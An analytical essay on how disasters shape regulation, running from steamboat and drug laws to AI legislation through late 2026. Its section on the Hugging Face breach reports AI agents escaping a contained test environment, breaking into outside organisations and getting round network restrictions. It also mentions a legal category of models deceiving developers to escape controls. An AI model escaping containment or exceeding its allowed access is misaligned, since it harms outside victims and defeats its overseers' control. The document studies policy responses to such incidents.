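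Ten of the twelve entries report some change in policy or practice. This is weak evidence of how often warnings work, because AI Impacts defines warning signs as events that activists used to win support and that shaped policy for decades. An accident that everybody ignored would be unlikely to qualify. The group also cautions that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly. Its results sometimes include developments that came before the event. For example, the entry for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island mentions the founding of the NRC in 1975.

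### The main cases side by side

The table compares 21 disasters, near-misses and exposés with two scientific warnings. An asterisk marks a lag measured to the date authorities passed or approved the rule, not the date it took effect.

| Trigger | Toll | Ready-made proposal | Regulatory lag | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle* explosion, 1838 | 151 deaths | Yes | Under 6 months | Replaced in 1852 |
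| Steamboat losses, 1852 | Over 80 deaths on the *Henry Clay* | In part | 5 to 7 months | Lasted |
| *Our Seamen*, 1873 | Crews drowned every winter | Yes | 3 years,* 17 to an effective rule* | Strengthened in 1890 |
| Contaminated antitoxin, 1901 | 13 deaths | No | Under a year* | Lasted |
| Crash of 1929 | Shares fell almost 90% | In part | 3½ to 4½ years* | Partly repealed |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 73 to 105 deaths | All but the key clause | 8 months | Strengthened in 1962 |
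| Texas City, 1947 | About 581 deaths | No | Only port rules tightened | No wider regime |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | In part | 26 months* | Lasted |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Thousands of injured children, mostly abroad | Yes | Under a year* | Eased from the 1980s |
| *Unsafe at Any Speed*, 1965 | Close to 50,000 road deaths that year | In part | 26 months | Lasted |
| Tuskegee exposé, 1972 | Dozens of deaths | Yes | 2 years* | Lasted |
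| Gene-splicing warning, 1974 | None | No | 2 years, guidelines only | Relaxed from 1979 |
| CFC theory, 1974 | None known | No | 4 years | Global phase-out followed |
| Seveso, 1976 | No immediate deaths | No | 7½ years | Extended repeatedly |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Over $1 billion | No | Under 2 years | Lasted |
| Bhopal, 1984 (US right-to-know act) | At least 3,787 deaths | Yes | 2½ years | Lasted |
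| Chernobyl, 1986 (notification treaty) | About 30 early deaths, perhaps 9,000 later | Yes | 6 months | Lasted |
| Crisis of 2008 | Nearly 9 million families lost homes | In part | 22 months* | Weakened in 2018 |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Brief fall in share prices | In part | 5 weeks* | Refined from 2013 |
| West, 2013 | 15 deaths | Yes | No federal listing of the fertiliser | Related rule repeatedly reversed |
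| Beirut, 2020 | Over 200 deaths | No | No comparable reform by end of 2025 | None to judge |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Nearly 15 million deaths in two years | No | 5 years to a treaty* | US reforms partly undone |
| Washington collision, 2025 | 67 deaths | Yes | No law by mid-November 2026 | None to judge |

Sixteen of the 21 events (76 percent) led to substantial new rules. This figure is not an estimate of how often disasters lead to laws, because most of these events are famous partly for the laws that followed them. The sample is also weighted heavily towards the United States.

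A hand-picked set of cases can still refute a claim that something always or never happens. The ban on CFC spray cans shows that legislators do not always wait for a disaster, and Texas City and Beirut show that even a terrible disaster does not guarantee reform. Comparing the Flash Crash with COVID-19 shows that the size of the toll is a poor guide to the speed of the response.

The cases can also suggest explanations that a larger study could test. Seven of the events led to a rule within a year, and in all but the antitoxin case, at least part of the proposal or a close model already existed. The collision near Washington and the explosion at West show that having a proposal ready is not enough. The pattern among the fast laws may partly reflect how historians work, because they look for the origins of laws that passed and have less reason to look for forgotten drafts after disasters that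 changed nothing.

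## Whether laws written after a crisis are good laws

Legislators who rush to respond to a disaster may adopt untested rules, aim them at the wrong problem, or impose costs greater than the danger they remove. The legal scholar Roberta Romano thinks American financial law goes wrong so regularly that she calls the pattern an "iron law". According to *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Congress legislates in a crisis, before anyone understands the causes. It turns to ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly, and the resulting laws contain mistakes and are hard to change because of checks and balances.

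### Haste: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts with misleading accounts. A reform bill moved slowly through Congress until the following summer, when another huge accounting fraud came to light at the telecommunications company WorldCom. With elections due that autumn, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks.

Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of the act's rules. Every listed company had to have an audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, and all of the committee's members had to be independent of management. The act also banned companies from buying most consulting services from their auditors, banned them from lending money to their executives, and required the executives to certify the accounts.

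Romano found sixteen studies of independent audit committees, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required. Ten found no benefit from full independence, one gave inconsistent results, and she judged three of the other five unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a director with financial expertise mattered more, but the act only made companies disclose whether they had one. The Senate also turned a proposed disclosure rule for loans to executives into a ban without debate.

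She argues that Congress could have known all this and ignored it. That is partly unfair, because seven of the sixteen studies are dated 2003 or later, although at least one had circulated earlier as a draft. The audit committee rule was also less hasty than it looks, because stock exchanges had required independent committees since 1999, with some exceptions allowed.

The most disputed requirement of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404, made companies pay their auditors to check their systems for preventing theft and fraud. Congress had copied it from a 1991 banking law without considering what it would cost small companies. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the act and found that the direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller firms. But in 2007 the new audit regulator relaxed its instructions to auditors, and most companies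 in a later survey said this had cut their costs by a quarter or more. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies.

Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did more good than harm. Companies' accounts seem to have become more reliable, but the research is too weak to show that the act was the reason. Its costs are much easier to measure than its benefits, because companies know what they paid their auditors but nobody can count the frauds the act may have prevented. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that Congress drafted the act unevenly and did not vet it in the usual way, but thinks it improved how companies were run.

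Romano therefore makes a good case that Congress chose some rules without much evidence, but not that those rules did harm. Her other examples also weaken the link between speed and quality. The securities acts of 1933 and 1934 came years after the crash and followed long hearings, so Congress did not rush them, yet Romano still doubts that they were worth their cost.

### Misdirection: flying hours and lifeboats

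A crisis can also help pass a law that has little to do with it. Enron's collapse revived a stalled campaign finance bill, although the company's political donations had not caused its bankruptcy. After the First World War, American farm prices collapsed because European produce had returned to the world market. Farm groups blamed speculators, and in 1921 they won a federal law regulating the trade in grain futures. Romano points out that the law did nothing to reduce the grain surplus, and the farm crisis went on for years.

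The rule that most American airline co-pilots need 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from as few as 250, is a similar case. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. He had more than 3,000 hours and the first officer had more than 2,000, so both already exceeded the 1,500-hour minimum. The NTSB did not recommend a minimum number of hours, but victims' families campaigned for one and Congress imposed it in 2010.

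The 1,500-hour rule is somewhat relevant to the crash, because Colgan had hired both pilots before they reached 1,500 hours. But new pilots often build up their hours by teaching in small aircraft, which does not teach them how to recover an airliner from a stall. Defenders of the rule note that almost sixteen years passed before the next major crash of an American airliner, the Washington collision of 2025. But the 2010 law also led to better stall training, stricter limits to prevent pilot fatigue and a shared database of pilots' records. These changes addressed weaknesses that the investigation had found, so they are at least as likely to explain the long gap between crashes.

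In a worse case, a safety measure may have contributed to the next disaster. The *Titanic* had lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard when it sank in April 1912, and more than 1,500 died. In March 1915 Congress passed the Seamen's Act, which required ships to carry more boats and rafts. A shipping executive had warned that the extra weight could capsize some steamers on the Great Lakes.

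The *Eastland*, an excursion steamer based in Chicago, had a history of leaning dangerously. Hilton (1995) recounts in *Eastland* that in early July 1915, before the act took effect, its owners added three lifeboats and six rafts high on the ship. The extra boats allowed it to legally carry more passengers. On 24 July it rolled over beside its dock with about 2,500 people aboard, and 844 of them died. It capsized too quickly for anyone to launch the boats.

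The lifeboats were one of several causes, as the ship was already unstable before they were added and its crew handled the ballast badly. But the new rules suited a liner that took more than two hours to sink in the open ocean, not a top-heavy steamer in a river. Requiring a stability test on each ship after the boats were added would have been a cheap precaution.

### Overreach: fewer drugs and closed reactors

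A law can address the right danger and still do more harm than good. The best-known claim of this kind concerns the 1962 drug amendments, which Congress passed in the alarm over thalidomide. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used figures from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on market size. On that basis, American companies should have kept introducing about 41 new chemical compounds a year, but from 1963 to 1970 they introduced about 16 a year.

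Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been useful. He reasoned that if useless new drugs had often fooled doctors before 1962, sales of those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He found little sign of this and concluded that most of the lost drugs would have been worth having. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

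The main weakness is that Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole decline. The number of new drugs had been falling for about three years before Congress acted, perhaps because researchers had used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) tried to allow for these other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation reduced innovation, but by much less than Peltzman's method implies.

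A count of drugs also gives the same weight to a cure and a minor variation on an old pill. Peltzman's assumption that doctors soon recognised useless drugs looks doubtful too. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products that it had approved before the amendments and found 1,051 of them ineffective. His study is good evidence that strict approval causes some drugs to be delayed or abandoned, but weaker evidence that this harm exceeded the benefit. The harm is easy to overlook because the patients who might have benefited from those drugs do not know it.

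The reactor closures after Fukushima are a clearer example of a reaction doing harm. Japan had to import more fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimate that the higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, causing at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of the population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600, roughly twice the number of deaths linked to the evacuation.

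*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) uses hourly data to estimate how German power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and it estimates the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, most of it from some 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution.

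Whether the closures were worthwhile depends on what they prevented. Rose and Sweeting's rate of one core melt in 3,704 years of operation implies that the eight reactors Germany closed in 2011 would have had one about every 460 years. At $12 billion a year, the closures would pay for themselves only if that accident cost about $5.5 trillion, more than thirty times the cost of Fukushima. Older reactors may be more dangerous than average, and Wheatley and colleagues' work on extreme accidents suggests that nobody can set a firm upper limit on the loss. But the deaths from coal smoke were close to certain, and Germany could have closed its coal plants first.

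### The realistic alternative

These criticisms compare a crisis law with a better one that legislators might never have passed. Coffee thinks the greater danger after a financial crisis is too little reform. The history of drug law supports him, because the most useful part of the 1938 act was the clause that Congress added after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Even Romano accepts that it is unrealistic to ask Congress to wait for better information before acting in a crisis.

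Laws passed in calmer times can also be bad. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a comparison of early technology laws, includes Britain's Red Flag Acts among those that did unintended harm. From 1865, someone had to walk in front of every steam-powered road vehicle with a red flag, although no great disaster had occurred. To show that crises make laws worse, researchers would have to compare crisis laws with others. Romano (2024) has begun to do this for finance and finds that the two kinds differ significantly in regulatory impact, but a larger impact is not necessarily a worse one.

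Ready-made proposals partly address the problem of haste, because someone has had time to think about them. Romano considers them part of the problem, because their supporters offer the same solution whatever the crisis. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* disputes her account. It examines seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that sponsors rarely got a proposal through without substantial changes, and that close elections and a bank merger, as well as crises, could set off reform.

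Legislators can also correct mistakes later, as they did with section 404, but they are often slow to do it. Romano notes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that small companies waited eight years for their exemption. She adds that the regulators relaxed the rule partly because Congress was threatening to do it itself.

### Expiry dates

Romano's main remedy is to give crisis laws an expiry date, known as a sunset clause. In her full version, the law would also state how to judge its success, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses could still get loans. Before the law expired, a panel of independent experts would recommend that Congress renew, revise or repeal it. If the relevant committees did nothing, the recommendation would go to a vote automatically.

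Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later had to debate those powers again. It made most of them permanent in 2006. But in 2015 the government's power to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk came up for renewal after a leak had revealed how it was being used, and Congress ended the practice. Without the deadline, opponents would have found it harder to force a vote.

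Coffee objects that the industry's lobbyists would dominate such a review in Congress. Romano replies that trade unions and public pension funds lobby too, and that the review would be more visible than quiet changes by an agency. Romano's reply is more convincing for finance than for safety, because people who live near a dangerous plant have no comparable organization to represent them.

An expiry date also lets a law disappear by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the security programme for sites with dangerous chemicals, but it lapsed because one senator blocked a quick vote. No review had found the programme useless. Legislators can also renew a measure without much thought, as Congress may have done with the moratorium on private-spaceflight rules.

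Some businesses also need to know that the rules will last. Romano dismisses this worry for finance, where products change quickly, but contrasts finance with drug development, which takes much longer. Her argument therefore gives less support to expiry dates for laws on medicines. The same problem applies to laws on aircraft and reactors, which companies build to run for decades.

### Reviews and preparation

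A compulsory review without an expiry date avoids much of this trouble. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed that Congress should have to vote on the results of such reviews, but that a programme should continue if Congress did not agree on a change. This protects a useful law from a minority that wants to let it lapse, but makes a bad law harder to remove. For rules that prevent rare disasters, this seems better than an expiry date, because many people could die before anyone noticed that a repeal was a mistake.

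Some American states tried regular reviews in the 1970s but abandoned them because part-time legislators had too little time. Romano would have an expert panel do most of the reviewing. She would also let regulators waive rules that turn out badly and test alternatives on a small scale. Small trials can measure what a rule costs, but they can rarely show whether it prevents an accident that happens once every few decades.

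Better preparation could prevent some mistakes. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) recommends permanent expert bodies that investigate crises and propose reforms. Such a body could check whether a ready-made bill addresses what actually went wrong. The United States already had one for aviation, the NTSB, which had published its findings on the Colgan crash six months before the country adopted the 1,500-hour rule. Congress could have asked the NTSB to assess the rule before voting on it, which would have taken far less than the three years the FAA then needed to put it into force.

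## AI law and AI incidents up to December 2026

By the start of December 2026, no AI system was known to have caused a disaster. The European Union and three American states passed the first laws on frontier AI because of the harm it might do, rather than in response to a crisis. Other AI laws followed scandals over chatbots and faked nude pictures. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, broke into several organisations' computer systems. Members of Congress introduced many bills in response, but Congress had passed none of them by 2 December.

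### Europe's AI Act and its delay

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. It became law in August 2024 but applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

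The EU AI Act's main high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. That is a fair reason for a delay, but rules written before a disaster also run a greater risk of being postponed, because no recent disaster makes the delay embarrassing.

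In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes a case from her work as an AI auditor, in which a university's chatbot had begun opening students' personal records that it did not need. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, and no rule required one. She notes that even for high-risk systems, a near-miss that does no harm would not count as a serious incident under the act.

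### California's veto and the law that followed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who complained of a "history with technology of waiting for harms to happen", as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. Developers of the largest models would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

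Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used for anything risky.

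Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. It too selects models by size, covering those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so that objection cannot have been decisive. The more important difference is that SB 53 demands much less. The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets these duties:

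- **Reports on new models.** Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it by the time of release.
- **A safety framework.** Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish, and follow, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
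- **Internal use.** The same large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, normally every three months.
- **Incidents.** Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

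California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 creates only a light safety regime, because each company writes most of its own safety rules. Like the first Seveso directive, it makes companies describe their own hazards, but it assigns no office to check those descriptions.

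### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The final act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

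Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, went further in one respect by making large developers hire independent auditors to check whether they comply. This is a first for an American state AI law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The audits are annual, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Fines can reach $3 million per violation, the Daily Herald reports. Disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the audits and safety frameworks start in January 2028.

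Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, because a company that sells its models nationwide has to comply with all three states' laws. Not all AI companies opposed this legislation. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, an Anthropic official says his company was the first AI laboratory to support the Illinois bill.

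These laws may have come early partly because they were easy to comply with. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. American makers of spray cans had likewise begun to switch to other designs before the government banned CFCs. SB 1047, which would have placed a heavier burden on developers, failed.

### Chatbots and faked pictures

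The laws on children and sexual images followed harm to identifiable people. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a fictional character. His mother sued the company, Character.AI, that October. In January 2025 a California senator introduced SB 243, which Newsom signed in October. Since January 2026, the law has required companies that offer companion chatbots in California to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

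Sexualised deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, led to a federal law. In 2023 a student in Texas used an app to make nude pictures of classmates, and one of the girls later campaigned with Senator Ted Cruz for a law. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and it became law in May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request.

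Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and some children. That July, the EU's Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which addressed harms that had mostly not happened. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, after the Grok images had been in the news.

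These are the clearest cases of AI reform after an exposé. Each law matched the harm fairly closely and restricted conduct that almost nobody would defend in public. None of the laws deals with catastrophic risk.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents in the test escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks.

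Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations, according to Anadolu Agency. By late September the two companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, though the total does not show how many were serious.

The intrusion was real, but no deaths or very large losses followed, so the breach was a near-miss. It met Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than most near-misses do. Hugging Face, an outside victim, reported the attack publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers. By contrast, the United crew that misread its clearance near Dulles in 1974 told only its own airline.

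The companies acted before any legislature. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got round network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, and it later shelved a model planned for release in October. No law required these steps, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. In the gene-splicing pause of 1974, by contrast, scientists held back an agreed list of experiments.

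It is debatable whether California's law required a report of the breach. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke such deception. The law focused on more dramatic accidents than the one that happened, as American reactor rules did before Three Mile Island.

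### Two bills in two days

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill to the breach the same day. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Developers that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

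The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption is sensible because companies should be free to provoke dangerous behaviour in an isolated environment, but it should end when the behaviour spreads beyond that environment.

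Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers, and would require developers to report incidents. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development or use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describe these powers.

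The breach can explain little of the FRONTIER Act's origin, because Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft of its predecessor on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The breach gave the existing proposal a larger audience.

The same caution applies to two laws that Newsom signed in early September. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and a state agency has until January 2028 to designate these organisations. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Both bills became law seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had introduced them in 2025.

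### A resignation and a Senate bill

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were soon negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people with knowledge of the talks who said the resignation was the main motive.

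That is strong testimony about timing, but it comes from unnamed sources. The resignation was also an unusual exposé, because Coxon mostly disclosed what he and his colleagues believed, whereas Peter Buxtun gave reporters the facts of the Tuskegee study. The talks also took place a few weeks after the hacking disclosures, and Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* attributed the growing concern to both the disclosures and the resignation.

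The senators discussed a "duty of care", under which developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws.

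For a few days in September, AI companies and advocacy groups seemed to agree on the need for tighter limits on AI. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on the 9th, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged a slower pace of development on the 12th. On the 16th, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with members as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked senators for binding government standards. It cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers.

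President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested he would not sign new rules. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. American aviation leaders did ask for regulation in the 1920s, though they expected it to bring them customers. Time was also short, because the House planned to sit for only one more week before the November elections. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

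That same day Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Unlike INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, the accord has no regulator backing it. An executive order of 2 June had already ruled out compulsory licensing of new models and provided only for voluntary government testing, according to MeriTalk.

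### Washington against the states

Federal opposition to state AI laws began before the breach and continued after it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws.

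Two states backed down in 2026. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The bill's Republican author later unseated a state senator (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026) and plans to reintroduce it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

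In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker version based on notices. The original act, which had not yet taken effect, would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. The privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

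Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could improve safety if one strong national rule protected people in all fifty states. It could also spare companies from conflicting definitions. The danger is a weak federal law that cancels stronger state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

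### The elections and the new bills

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many respondents may have been thinking about electricity bills, because the question combined the two issues and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

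A week later Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which comes closest to prior approval. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before release, and they could generally release it only after following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, normally 30 days and extendable once by the same length, the developer could release the model. The 1938 drug act had a similar rule, which Congress abolished after thalidomide.

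Twenty-six House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Its founders named the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to gather experts quickly after an incident to brief Congress. The same day, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

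The table shows how far each measure had got by 2 December 2026.

| Measure | What preceded it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Forecasts of harm | Partly in force, high-risk rules delayed |
| California SB 53 | Forecasts of harm | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Forecasts of harm | Enacted, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Forecasts of harm | Enacted, effective January 2027, audits from 2028 |
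| California SB 243 | A boy's suicide | In force |
| Take It Down Act | Faked pictures of schoolgirls | In force |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | The Grok scandal | In force from 2 December |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills from 2025, signed after the breach | Enacted, main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The breach | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | A draft from June, then the breach | Introduced, under revision |
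| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents | Stalled in September |
| American AI Security Act | The summer's incidents and the elections | Introduced |

### Which sequence fits

The frontier AI laws in force or due to start in January were written before any disaster. Even Illinois, the latest of the three states, acted before the July breach. This is good evidence against the claim that governments will regulate frontier AI only after a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that they will regulate it strictly, because none of these laws requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model.

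The near-misses of 2026 have so far changed the agenda more than the law. It is too early to call this a case without reform, because little more than four months had passed by early December and most of the successful reforms in other industries took longer. If Congress passes a law in 2027, historians will have to judge how much the breach, Coxon and an election in which AI was a leading issue each contributed.

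Trump can still veto a bill, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, it would also need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, where seven Republicans helped found the caucus.

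## Whether AI can be regulated by learning from disasters

Congress took almost three decades after the *Aetna* exploded in 1824 to enact a steamboat law that worked. Hundreds of passengers died in the meantime, but the country survived and learned from the losses. Whether governments can safely regulate AI the same way depends on how bad its worst accidents could be and whether smaller ones will come first.

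### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the article *No Risk is the Highest Risk of All* that people become safer mainly by taking risks and correcting their mistakes. In April 1979, just after the accident at Three Mile Island, he asked in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to American Scientist, whether the accident had proved him wrong (Wildavsky 1979). He answered that it had not, because in his view accidents show that risk is part of life.

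Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* contrasts two ways of handling danger, according to *Carrying the Fire*, an unsigned essay about the book. Under "anticipation", a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug until its maker proves it safe. Wildavsky called this approach "trial without error", because nobody may try anything until they can show that it will not go wrong. Under "resilience", people deal with dangers as they appear and learn from them.

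The website Contemporary Thinkers summarises two of his objections to it. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, people may replace it with one they know much less about. If the law fixes the "safest" way of doing something, nobody can try a better one. Germany's response to Fukushima fits the first objection, since coal replaced much of the nuclear power, although coal's dangers were well known.

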